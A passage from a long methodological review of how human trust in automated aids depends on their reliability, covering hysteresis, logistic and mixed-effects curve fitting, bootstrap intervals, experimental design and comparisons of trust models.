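| Wrong | Wrong | 67% | 73% |

On the second search, about 29 of 32 people whose first session had been good submitted the suggestion, compared with about 24 of 33 whose first session had been bad. Whether the second session was good or bad made almost no difference. If trust had inertia, the second session should have mattered more because it was more recent. But the gap could be due to chance (p is around 0.1), and the figures exclude people who didn't open the suggestion.

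These groups could differ widely by chance. On the first search, before anyone had seen any advice, the proportion of each group that opened the suggestion ranged from 54% to 85%.

Šabanović, Kapadia and colleagues (2025) also report that trust depended on the timing and severity of errors as well as on accuracy. Their 364 participants judged a classifier that either made no errors or made them at the beginning, at the end or at random points.

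### Three possible causes

With inertia, trust is still moving toward the level that current reliability would eventually produce. The gap between the two paths closes if reliability stays constant for long enough.

The gap persists if first impressions last. People may decide early what sort of system they are dealing with, then pay less attention or explain away whatever doesn't fit. Two groups with different first impressions could watch the same automation for hundreds of trials and still trust it differently.

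Disuse can also keep trust below reliability if operators who switch to manual control can't see how the automation is working. That may be why trust did not recover fully in Lee and Moray's experiment when the pump improved. Something similar could happen with the house search. Among people whose system was always wrong, the proportion who opened its suggestion fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last. If the advice had become accurate at that point, most of the group would not have noticed.

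An experiment could separate the three by extending Hutchinson's design. One group would start with 90% reliability and the other with 60%, then both would spend several hundred trials at 75%. Half of each group would see how the automation did on every trial, and the other half would see this only on trials when they used it.

| Cause | Final gap if everyone sees every outcome | Final gap if people see outcomes only when using the automation |
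|---|---|---|
| Inertia | None | None, provided people keep using it |
| Lasting first impression | Remains | Remains |
| Disuse | None | Remains among people who stopped using it |

In Fox's 1996 plan, two of the three groups would have reached the 80% trip straight after a perfect one, but one group started at 100% accuracy and the other at 60%. If trust depends only on the last trip or so, the two groups should trust the 80% system about equally. If first impressions last, the group that started at 60% should trust it less.

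The evidence points to different causes in different experiments. A lasting first impression is the best candidate for the gap in Neyedli's third experiment. Disuse cannot explain that gap, because everyone saw every recommendation and every correct answer, and inertia cannot easily explain it either. The slow convergence in Hutchinson's experiments looks more like inertia, though the inertia is in perceived capability. Fox and Boehm-Davis's result could come from a lasting first impression, from inertia, or from drivers paying less attention to information they had learned to ignore.

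### A hysteresis model

Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, proposed treating path dependence as hysteresis, a term from physics. A piece of iron stays partly magnetised after a magnetic field is removed. Its magnetisation depends on past fields as well as the present one, so a graph of magnetisation against field forms a loop.

In the model, trust replaces magnetisation, and the accumulated match between what people expected and what they got replaces the magnetic field. A new user starts at the origin and moves up towards trust or down towards mistrust. After that, trust falls along one curve and recovers along a less steep one, and it never returns to the origin because experience has permanently changed what the person expects. The upper end of the loop is calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual ability, rather than the greatest possible trust.

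Unrein and colleagues also propose that trust becomes harder to change the longer it stays at either end of the loop. They cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which errors at the start of an interaction reduced trust more than errors after long use. This finding doesn't require a loop, because early errors would also matter more if people simply averaged the automation's past performance. One failure after ten successes lowers the overall success rate by 9 percentage points, while one failure after a hundred successes lowers it by only 1.

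The model does not directly plot trust against reliability, because a system that is right 80% of the time might exceed one person's expectations and disappoint another's. It could be adapted to do so by giving the paths for falling and rising reliability different midpoints. With midpoints of 65% and 80%, respectively, and a steepness of 20, trust at 75% reliability would be 88 out of 100 on the way down and 27 on the way up.

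Unrein and colleagues drew the loop without an equation and supported its parts with findings from earlier studies, but they did not fit their model to data. They also assumed that people must keep working with the system even when they distrust it, which rules out disuse as a cause of the loop.

Changing reliability at different speeds would be a good way to test what causes any gap between the two paths. If the cause is inertia that fades after a fixed number of trials, spreading the same change over 1,200 trials instead of 300 should narrow the gap. In Unrein and colleagues' model, the gap should stay or even widen, because people would spend longer at each end of the loop and become more resistant to change.

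## Estimating the midpoint and steepness

A researcher has to estimate midpoints from data to claim that trust drops near 70% reliability, or that it drops at one point as reliability falls and recovers at another as reliability rises. Most of the methods come from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, where researchers fit S-shaped curves to judgments such as which of two surfaces moved faster. The right method depends on whether people give yes-or-no answers or ratings, and on whether each person answers more than once.

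### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose 100 people try an automated pump and then say whether they would leave it on automatic. Half had a pump with 60% reliability, and 10 of those 50 say yes. The other half had one with 80% reliability, and 40 of those 50 say yes. Logistic regression models the logit of the probability of a yes, also called the log-odds, as a straight line:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

Here p is the probability of a yes and x is reliability. Software estimates the intercept a and slope b by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. In this example, the log-odds are −1.386 at 60% reliability and +1.386 at 80%, so b is 0.139 per percentage point and a is −9.70.

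The midpoint and steepness follow from a and b. At the midpoint p is 0.5, so the log-odds a + bx equal ln(1) = 0 and x = −a/b, which is 70% here. The steepness k is b. The log-odds are −ln 9 = −2.197 where p is 10% and 2.197 where p is 90%, so p rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39/k, or about 32 percentage points of reliability. k depends on the units of x, so a steepness of 0.139 per percentage point becomes 13.9 if reliability runs from 0 to 1.

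Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling psychophysical data in R*, point out that ordinary logistic regression is limited by fixing the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1. A few stray answers can then distort the whole curve. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials. If the observer gets every trial right in the easiest block, the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. If the observer blinks on one of those trials and guesses wrongly, the slope drops to 0.560, because a curve with a ceiling of 100% can only fit the error by becoming shallower. When they let the ceiling vary as well, the slope was 1.062.

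They recommend estimating the ceiling but keeping it between 94% and 100%, since attentive observers rarely make careless errors on more than 6% of trials. That range is too narrow for data on the use of automation. In Jieun Lee's milk plant, three of nine operators ran the pump only by hand. If those three would refuse even a perfectly reliable automatic pump, the ceiling would be about 67%, and fitting a model with a ceiling of 100% would produce a curve that is too shallow.

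### Trust ratings

Fitting trust ratings requires the full logistic curve, with its floor, ceiling, midpoint m and steepness k all estimated together. Software usually looks for the four values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the ratings. Trust at the midpoint is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which may not be the middle of the rating scale. If trust falls from a ceiling of 90 to a floor of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, the midpoint is where the curve passes 60.

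Measuring trust at only three levels of reliability cannot identify these four parameters. Suppose average trust is 30 at 60% reliability, 70 at 80% and 80 at 100%. The following curves all pass exactly through those averages.

| Floor | Ceiling | Midpoint | Steepness | Trust at 50% reliability | Trust at 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2 | 64.5% | 11.8 | 12 | 53 |
| 25 | 80.3 | 72.2% | 18.9 | 26 | 47 |
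| 29 | 80.1 | 74.7% | 26.6 | 29 | 40 |

Testing more people at the same three reliability levels would make the averages more precise but wouldn't narrow the choice between these curves. The choice remains open mostly because nobody has measured trust at the low reliability levels where it might level off. A researcher could assume a floor of 0 and get a single curve with a midpoint of 64.5%, but that midpoint would depend on the assumption. Adding a fourth level would usually be enough to estimate the four parameters, and checking whether the curve fits would take at least five.

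### Several answers from each person

Logistic regression treats answers as independent, but 20 answers from one person usually resemble each other more than answers from 20 people. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, explain that ordinary regression then gives invalid standard errors. Researchers can instead fit a curve for each person and analyse the midpoints. This ignores how precisely each midpoint is known, so someone with 20 trials counts as much as someone with 200.

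A mixed-effects model fits everyone's data at once and adds a personal term to the line, so person i has log-odds of a + u(i) + bx and a midpoint of −(a + u(i))/b. The model assumes that the u values are normally distributed across people and estimates their spread. If the standard deviation of u is 2 and the slope b is 0.2 per percentage point, individual midpoints have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

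This version has a random intercept, so people's curves have the same steepness but different midpoints. Adding a random slope lets steepness vary too. In both versions, −a/b is the midpoint for a typical person, whose u is zero. Averaging everyone's answers can give a shallower curve than that person's.

*Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the line so that the midpoint m is itself a parameter, which amounts to replacing a + bx with k(x − m). The analysis then gives a probability distribution for the midpoint directly, and researchers can include findings from earlier experiments.

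The same approach extends to ratings. *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024) fits several kinds of curve, including a four-parameter logistic, to the size of muscle responses as stimulation increases. In simulations with sparse data, sharing information between participants made threshold estimates more accurate. Trust ratings are similar in that the outcome is continuous and each person provides only a few measurements. However, sharing information between people cannot reveal the curve's lower plateau if nobody's data reach it.

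### Confidence intervals by bootstrap

The midpoint is a ratio with the slope in its denominator, so it can be very uncertain when the slope is close to zero. The delta method, a common shortcut for estimating this uncertainty, assumes that the parameter estimates are normally distributed. CRAN's *Package {MixedPsy}*, the manual for an R package, warns that the method can give the wrong variance and suggests a bootstrap as a slower but more reliable alternative.

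In *The psychometric function II*, Wichmann and Hill favour a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the curve to the real data.
2. Use the fitted curve to simulate a new set of answers, with the same stimulus levels and the same number of trials at each.
3. Fit the curve again to the simulated answers and record the midpoint and steepness.
4. Repeat this a large number of times, such as 2,000.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded midpoints as the confidence interval, and do the same for steepness.

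A non-parametric bootstrap resamples the real answers instead. Wichmann and Hill prefer the parametric bootstrap because people's exact scores are noisy, but that method relies on the fitted model being about right. They suggest repeating the simulation from eight nearby pairs of parameter values and keeping the widest interval. They also recommend bias-corrected and accelerated intervals, which adjust the endpoints when the simulated estimates are skewed or off-centre.

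None of this protects against a model that leaves out an important source of variation. When each person answers more than once, the simulation has to preserve the similarity among that person's answers. A non-parametric bootstrap can do this by resampling whole participants.

### Detecting a silent loss of reliability

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods to reanalyse an experiment from *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (Tan, Xu and Ma, 2026). Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each completed 12 scenarios, one for every combination of initial reliability (75% or 90%), loss of reliability (0, 5 or 10 percentage points) and type of error (false alarms or misses).

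Each scenario began with training, usually 60 trials plus another 40 if needed, in which participants learned how reliable the aid was. Over the next 100 trials, they checked each of its outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had fallen permanently. There was no signal from the aid when its reliability changed. According to the first paper, participants reported larger drops in reliability earlier and more accurately, and they were slower but more accurate when initial reliability was higher.

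For the second paper, Tan and colleagues asked whether each participant had pressed the button within 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. This turned 720 scenarios into 3,600 yes-or-no observations. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression with a random intercept for each participant:

log-odds of a report = −2.119 + 0.277x − 1.359h + 1.160w + 0.161xh + 0.031xw − 0.185hw + 0.035xhw + u

Here x is the loss in percentage points, and h is 0 for an initial reliability of 75% and 1 for 90%. The variable w is the logarithm of the number of trials, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and u is the participant's own tendency to report, with a standard deviation of 1.900. The coefficients for x, h, w and xh were statistically significant, and the other three were not.

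At 100 trials, w is about 1.147. With an initial reliability of 75%, the intercept is −2.119 + 1.160 × 1.147 = −0.788, and the slope is 0.277 + 0.031 × 1.147, or 0.312 with unrounded coefficients. The threshold, the loss of reliability that gives a 50% chance of a report, is therefore 0.788/0.312, or about 2.52 percentage points. For an initial reliability of 90%, the intercept is −2.359 and the slope is 0.514, so the threshold is 4.59 points. These thresholds are also the midpoints of the curves, because the model has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

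| Trials | Threshold from 75% (95% interval) | Threshold from 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.16 (14.40 to 25.31) | 15.67 (13.13 to 19.89) |
| 40 | 10.14 (8.18 to 12.34) | 9.65 (8.36 to 10.96) |
| 60 | 6.44 (4.65 to 8.21) | 7.12 (5.99 to 8.19) |
| 80 | 4.14 (2.40 to 5.81) | 5.62 (4.54 to 6.68) |
| 100 | 2.52 (0.72 to 4.13) | 4.59 (3.54 to 5.61) |

The intervals come from a parametric bootstrap. The first interval extends 7 points above its estimate but less than 4 below, and asymmetry like this makes the delta method risky. The thresholds for the two starting levels differ clearly only at 80 and 100 trials.

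#### Why the curves cross

After 100 trials, the fitted curves give a typical participant these chances of having reported a failure:

| Loss of reliability | Starting from 75% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who started with a 90% reliable aid were less likely to report a small loss of reliability than people who started with a 75% reliable aid, but their probability of reporting it rose faster as the loss grew. The two curves cross at a loss of about 7.8 points. The probability of a report rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 4.39/0.514 = 8.5 points for the 90% aid and 14.1 points for the 75% aid.

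Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability creates a strong expectation and makes people more cautious about reporting, so they dismiss the first few errors as chance. That would explain the delay. The steeper curve could have a simpler cause, since the number of errors varies less by chance when errors are rare. Over 100 trials, an unchanged aid with 90% reliability makes 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 if the errors are random. An aid with 75% reliability makes 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Five extra errors are therefore 1.7 standard deviations for the 90% aid and 1.2 for the 75% aid. On this basis alone, the curve from 90% should be about 1.4 times as steep as the curve from 75%. The ratio of Tan and colleagues' slopes is 1.65.

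Chance also affects how often people report a failure when nothing has changed. Someone who presses the button as soon as the errors run five ahead of what the training led them to expect is equally cautious with both aids. By a rough calculation, this person would still make about twice as many false reports with the 75% aid as with the 90% aid. In the fitted curves, false reports are more than three times as common with the 75% aid, so people are probably also more cautious about reporting a failure with the 90% aid.

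The false reports also change what the thresholds mean. The 2.52-point threshold corresponds to two or three extra errors in 100 trials, well within the range of chance, and people reach a 50% report rate there largely because they start from 31%. The fitted curves also give the loss at which the report rate is halfway between the false-report rate and 100%. This loss is 4.6 points when reliability starts at 75% (a 66% report rate) and 4.9 points when it starts at 90% (a 54% report rate). The difference is only 0.3 points, compared with about two points between the original thresholds. The lower threshold from 75% is therefore poor evidence that people detect small losses better when the aid starts out worse.

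Thresholds vary more between participants than between the two conditions. Dividing the standard deviation of u by the slopes gives a standard deviation in personal thresholds of 6.1 points in the 75% condition and 3.7 in the 90% condition. In the 75% condition, a participant one standard deviation more inclined to report than average would have a negative threshold, and a 75% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials even if the aid's reliability did not change.

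#### What the thresholds leave open

A failure report is a judgement about the aid, which is different from trust in it. Someone might notice and report a drop from 90% to 85% but still trust the aid almost as much as before. Another person might lose trust after two bad errors without believing that anything had changed. These curves also have the loss of reliability on the horizontal axis, so a 5-point loss is at the same place on that axis whether it leaves the aid at 85% or 70%. Their midpoints therefore don't show the reliability at which trust collapses.

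With only three levels of loss (0, 5 and 10 points), the data can only just test the shape of the curve. A logistic curve with a fixed floor and ceiling has two parameters, the midpoint and the steepness, so each condition has one level left to check the fit. Three levels are too few to estimate the floor and ceiling as well, although the false reports are a reason to want a floor.

The 20-trial thresholds of 18.16 and 15.67 points are extrapolated far beyond the losses participants experienced. Even with a loss of 10 points, the fitted chance of a report after 20 trials is only about 14% in both conditions. The 40-trial threshold from 75%, 10.14 points, is also just outside the tested range.

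The time windows reuse the same trials. Someone who presses the button on trial 15 counts as a yes in all five windows, and someone who never presses it counts as a no in all five. The random intercept accounts for similarity between a participant's answers, but not for the closer similarity between five records of the same scenario, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. In the worst case, where the five records carry no more information than one, the standard errors would be √5, or 2.2, times larger. The difference in steepness would still be significant (z would fall from 5.9 to 2.6), but the interval for the 2.07-point difference between the 100-trial thresholds would include zero. The correct standard errors lie between the published ones and this worst case. An analysis of the 100-trial results alone, or of the time until each report, would avoid the problem.

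The model also leaves out the type of error, so each curve combines scenarios with extra false alarms and scenarios with extra misses.

### Designing an experiment on trust

A trust curve would plot ratings of trust against reliability. Estimating its floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness takes at least four levels of reliability, and six or seven would also allow a check of the fit. According to Wichmann and Hill, a typical psychophysical experiment has between 4 and 10 stimulus levels, with 20 to 100 trials at each. Balestrucci and colleagues use nine levels in their simulated example.

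#### Where to place the levels

Wichmann and Hill found that putting most of the levels close to the expected midpoint gives poor estimates even of the midpoint, because the estimate depends on the whole curve. They simulated seven arrangements of six levels. The two arrangements with no level where performance was at least 95% had confidence intervals that were, on average, more than twice as wide as the best arrangement's. Moving one level from 75% performance to 95% improved all 12 of the estimates they compared. A good arrangement estimated the slope as precisely with about 300 trials as a poor one did with nearly 960.

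Testing at high levels helps partly because yes-or-no data vary less by chance when almost every answer is the same. Trust ratings may not become as consistent near the ceiling. Wichmann and Hill's simulated task also had a known floor of 50%, the score from guessing, whereas the floor for trust is unknown. An experiment on trust therefore needs reliability levels on both flat parts of the curve as well as on the slope.

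Existing experiments rarely test a range of reliabilities wide enough to include both ends of the curve. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) tested reliabilities from 62% to 70%, because earlier studies of how people's trust changes over time had stayed between 70% and 90%. On the example curve with a midpoint of 70% and a steepness of 20, trust would rise from 17 to 50 between 62% and 70% reliability, and from 50 to 98 between 70% and 90%.

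Since published thresholds run from 60% to 90%, a first experiment could test reliabilities of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The task should have many possible answers, so that an aid with 40% reliability is still better than guessing. If the steepness is about 20, the 10–90% width is 22 percentage points, and at least two levels will fall on the slope. If it is 50 or more, the width is under 9 points, and only one level or none may fall on the slope. In that case, the experiment could show that the drop is steep and roughly where it is, but measuring the steepness would need a second round with closer levels.

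Psychophysicists can choose each stimulus level based on earlier answers. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026) compares designs by how many stimuli they need to reduce error to 2% for a threshold and 10% for a whole curve. Trust researchers cannot change an aid's reliability on every trial, because people need many trials to learn how reliable it is. But the same idea could work between groups, using results from the first seven groups to choose the reliability for the eighth.

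#### How many trials people need

Participants can react to the automation's reliability only once they have some idea of what it is. If errors occur at random, the share of correct recommendations a participant sees after n trials has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the true reliability.

| Trials | Standard error at 70% reliability | Standard error at 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
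| 20 | 10.2 points | 6.7 points |
| 60 | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |

Someone who used a 70% reliable aid, counted its errors perfectly, and had to guess whether it was 70% or 80% reliable would be wrong about a third of the time after 20 trials, 14% of the time after 100, and about 6% of the time after 200. Experimenters can reduce this problem by fixing the number of errors in advance, as in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, so that everyone in a group sees the same share of correct recommendations.

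In short experiments, people's prior expectations can also make a sharp drop in trust look gradual. Suppose people begin as if they had already seen 20 trials with an aid that was right 75% of the time. After 40 real trials, only two thirds of their experience comes from the real aid, so their estimates of reliability differ by only two thirds as much as the actual reliabilities do. A curve of trust against actual reliability would then be two thirds as steep as it would be if people knew the reliability, and its 10–90% width would be 1.5 times as large. After 180 real trials, the curve would have 90% of its full steepness.

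The trials also have to show participants how reliable the aid is. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites earlier evidence that users are not sensitive to reliability without an accurate description of it or feedback. A description would save time, but the trust ratings might then reflect the stated figure more than the aid's performance. It would be reasonable to run about 200 trials with feedback after each, then ask participants to rate their trust and estimate the aid's reliability. If the 70% and 80% groups gave nearly the same estimates, similar trust in those groups would provide little evidence about the shape of the curve.

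The stakes should be the same at every reliability level. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) simulates people for whom gathering information takes effort, with 100 choices at each of 19 stimulus levels. Higher rewards made the fitted curves steeper and brought the floor and ceiling closer to 0 and 1, while the midpoint stayed about the same. If operators respond similarly, a curve measured in a low-stakes laboratory task would be less steep than the curve in a control room.

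#### How many people

Each person should experience only one reliability level, since trust can depend on the reliability they experienced earlier. This requires a larger sample. Trust ratings in Gegoff and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 17.5% of its range. With 50 people at each of seven levels, 350 in all, each group's average would have a standard error of about 2.5% of the range.

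The midpoint estimate is less precise when the curve is shallow or trust covers only part of the scale. If trust falls across the whole scale with a steepness of 20, it changes by 5% of the scale for each percentage point of reliability near the midpoint. An error of 2.5% of the scale in one group's average then shifts the curve by half a percentage point of reliability. With a steepness of 5, the same error shifts it by two points, or by five points if trust also covers only 40% of the scale. The real uncertainty would be larger because the floor and ceiling also have to be estimated, and a shallow curve may not reach either of them between 40% and 100% reliability. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can simulate ratings from several plausible curves, fit each set and see how widely the estimated midpoints vary.

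## Testing the S-shape against other shapes

Software will estimate a midpoint and a steepness from almost any set of trust ratings, even when trust doesn't follow a logistic curve. To establish that the curve is S-shaped, a researcher has to show that a logistic curve predicts the ratings better than other plausible shapes do.

### Five shapes

In these formulas, T is trust, r is reliability from 0 to 1, U and L are the highest and lowest levels of trust, and c is a threshold.

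- **Straight line:** T = a + br. Every percentage point of lost reliability costs the same amount of trust.
- **Bent line:** T = U if r is at least c, and T = U − b(c − r) if r is lower. Trust stays constant until reliability drops below c, then declines steadily, so c is a true threshold.
- **Step:** T = U if r is at least c, and T = L if r is lower. This is the minimum standard that Fox took from Muir's theory.
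- **Logistic curve:** T = L + (U − L)/(1 + exp(−k(r − m))). Trust falls slowly at first, fastest at the midpoint m, and slowly again below it.
- **Curve steepest near perfection:** for example, T = U − b(1 − r)^α, with α between 0 and 1. The first failures cost the most trust.

The table gives an example of each, with trust falling from about 100 at perfect reliability to about 0 at 50%.

| Reliability | Straight line | Bent line, c = 80% | Step, c = 75% | Logistic, m = 75%, k = 20 | Steepest near perfection, α = 0.5 |
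|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 90% | 80 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 55 |
| 80% | 60 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 37 |
| 70% | 40 | 67 | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| 60% | 20 | 33 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As reliability drops from 100% to 90%, trust falls by 45 points on the curve that is steepest near perfection, by 20 on the straight line, and by 4 or less on the bent line, the step and the logistic curve. A large drop in trust over this range would therefore be evidence against an S-shape with a midpoint of 75%, even if the experiment tested no reliability near 75%. To tell the last three shapes apart, an experiment needs to test several reliability levels between about 60% and 85%.

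### Sensitivity to the first errors

Research on forecasting supports the idea that the first errors matter most. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 people. Diminishing sensitivity means that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

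Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes several of the designs. In one, people could pay to upgrade to a better forecasting model, and would pay more for a model with a higher chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, people did forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty, and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. More uncertainty makes a perfect forecast less likely for any forecaster, but it made people more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

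Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, measured the effect of each unit of error. About 250 people imagined predicting that a flower would have five spotted petals, then rated how happy they would be with their performance for each possible outcome from five spotted petals down to none. The first petal of error lowered the average rating by 2.30 points on a nine-point scale, and no later petal lowered it by more than 0.95. In a similar study about predicting the roll of a die, the first unit of error lowered the average rating by 5.25 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.20.

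These ratings measure happiness with a forecast, not trust in automation. If trust responds the same way, it should fall most at the first errors rather than below some threshold. But that prediction is about the size of errors, while reliability measures how often they happen.

Dietvorst writes the penalty for an error of size e as e^α, with α below 1. Suppose trust falls in proportion to the average penalty. If a pump is always slightly off target and α is 0.5, the first 1% of error lowers trust as much as an increase from 1% to 4%, so trust falls fastest near zero error. Now suppose an aid with reliability r is either exactly right or wrong by a fixed amount e. Its average penalty is (1 − r)e^α, which rises in a straight line as reliability falls. Trust in this aid would fall fastest near perfect reliability only if people also minded each additional failure less than the last, which is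 a separate assumption.

The research is more directly relevant to whether people use automation. In another of Dietvorst's studies, 250 people chose between three models. For a skewed distribution, one model predicted the mean, another the median and the third the most common value. The third model had the best chance of being exactly right, and 61% chose it. People who choose this way might give up a reliable system after a few errors if they think they could be perfect themselves.

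### Guo and Yang's trust model

A model of how people learn from successes and failures can also produce a curve that is steepest near perfection. Guo and Yang represent trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution for a quantity between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, which act as running scores for successes (S) and failures (F). Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

T = S/(S + F)

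Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to S, and each failure adds a fixed weight, w_f, to F. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w_s at 20 and w_f at 50. If both scores start at 50, trust starts at 50%. Five successes raise it to 75% (150/200), and a failure then lowers it to 60% (150/250). After 50 successes, trust is 95%, and a failure lowers it only to 91%, so trust in the model stabilises with experience.

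If reliability stays the same for long enough, the starting scores stop mattering and trust settles at:

T = r·w_s/(r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

The earlier example, in which failures counted three times as much as successes, is one case of this formula. If successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50, trust settles at 78% when reliability is 90%, 62% when it is 80%, 48% when it is 70% and 38% when it is 60%, so the curve is again steepest near perfect reliability. No choice of weights gives an S-shape, because equal weights give a straight line and unequal weights give a curve whose slope either rises or falls all the way along. Most of the people whose ratings Guo and Yang analysed gave failures more weight than successes, so their curves should also be steepest near perfect reliability.

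In log-odds, the same formula is ln(T/(1 − T)) = ln(r/(1 − r)) + ln(w_s/w_f). *Learning to Trust* (2026) uses a more general version of this to describe how people turn an AI's stated confidence, c, into an estimate of its accuracy, v:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w·ln(c/(1 − c))

The intercept b represents baseline trust in the AI, and the slope w represents sensitivity to its stated confidence. People adjust both after each trial, according to how far the outcome differed from what they expected.

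If researchers used this formula for trust, with reliability in place of stated confidence, w would determine the shape. A value of 1 gives Guo and Yang's curve, a value below 1 gives a curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle, and a value above 1 gives an S-shape. For example, with w at 3 and b at −3.3, trust is 96, 70, 32 and 11 at reliabilities of 90, 80, 70 and 60%. A researcher could test for an S-shape by estimating w and checking whether its confidence interval lies entirely above 1. The log-odds of perfect reliability are infinite, so a group with a perfect aid would have to be handled separately.

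### Published comparisons of trust models

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones detected threats with 70, 80 or 90% reliability. For each person, the model used the first ten trust ratings, every tenth rating after that and the other 38 people's data to predict the remaining ratings.

| Model | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
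|---|---|
| Guo and Yang's Beta model | 0.072 |
| Linear time-series model based on Lee and Moray's | 0.101 |
| Optimo, an earlier probabilistic model | 0.139 |

Guo and Yang reduced Optimo's inputs to the robots' record of success and failure, as they had for the linear model. Frequent trust ratings also help keep the Beta model's predictions accurate. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. A useful further comparison would be with the assumption that trust stays at its last reported value.

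The Beta model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang found one group whose trust fluctuated widely and another, the "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low however the drones performed. A disbeliever's curve of trust against reliability would be flat, so including disbelievers in an average would make any real drop in trust look smaller.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues compared models of trust for individuals, groups and a whole population in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. Fifty-one people supervised a formation of robots searching for 30 survivors and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted each model to one session and tested it on the next. Letting trust depend on two earlier values instead of one made little difference to the predictions.

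Williams and colleagues also sorted people into three clusters by how their trust responded to good and bad performance. About 59% responded to both at a similar rate, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. The models for the two smaller clusters had a lower worst-case error in the second session than the models fitted to each individual. The researchers think the individual models overfitted, picking up quirks of the first session that did not recur. But the smallest cluster had only about four people. If its worst-case error covers only those four, it would probably be lower than the worst case among 51 people even if the model were no better.

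*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares 18 models of how people's beliefs about an AI change over ten trials. Some assume inertia, some that people weigh evidence correctly, and others thresholds, lasting first impressions or different responses to successes and failures. The main comparison uses models that predict a person's whole sequence of beliefs from the first belief and the AI's record. A secondary comparison uses models that are given the person's last report before predicting the next change.

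The second kind of prediction is much easier. In the memory task from *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, trust changed by only 1 to 5 points per trial on average, so a model that repeated the last rating would often be close, even if it didn't use reliability at all.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares simpler ways of estimating trust, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five interactions, or how much more accurate it has been than the user. The researchers set up the estimators using 45 sessions and evaluated them on another 30.

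All these comparisons concern trial-to-trial changes in trust. A model could predict those changes well without showing how trust, once it has stabilized, differs between, say, 60% and 95% reliability.

### Misleading shapes

#### Limits of the rating scale

The limits of a rating scale can flatten both ends of a curve. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 100, and their underlying trust rises by 2.5 points for each percentage point of reliability, reaching an average of 125 for a perfect aid. Individuals vary around the average with a standard deviation of 20, and anyone whose trust falls outside the scale marks the nearer end, 0 or 100.

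| Reliability | Average feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 | 99 |
| 90% | 100 | 92 |
| 80% | 75 | 74 |
| 70% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 25 | 26 |
| 50% | 0 | 8 |
| 40% | −25 | 1 |

Trust ratings form an S-curve, although the trust people feel changes linearly with reliability. The rating scale could also hide a curve that is steepest near perfect reliability, if people's trust in both perfect and nearly perfect automation exceeds the top of the scale.

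The ends of the rating scale may be limiting the ratings if many are exactly 0 or 100, or if they vary less as their average approaches either end. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the final ratings was 25.7 for the 70% reliable aid, 17.0 for the 80% aid and 15.0 for the 90% aid, while the average rose from 57 to 82. That pattern is consistent with a ceiling effect, but people might also agree more about good aids than about mediocre ones.

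#### Averaging people who switch abruptly

As with Gao and Lee's simulated operators, a group's average use of automation can change smoothly with reliability even if each operator switches abruptly. For example, two groups might each have ten operators who use the automation whenever its reliability is at or above a personal switching point, and never below it. In the first group, the switching points cluster around the middle, at 55, 63, 68, 72, 74, 76, 78, 82, 87 and 95%. In the second, they are evenly spaced from 55% to 95%.

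| Reliability | Share using automation, clustered points | Share using automation, evenly spaced points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 40% |
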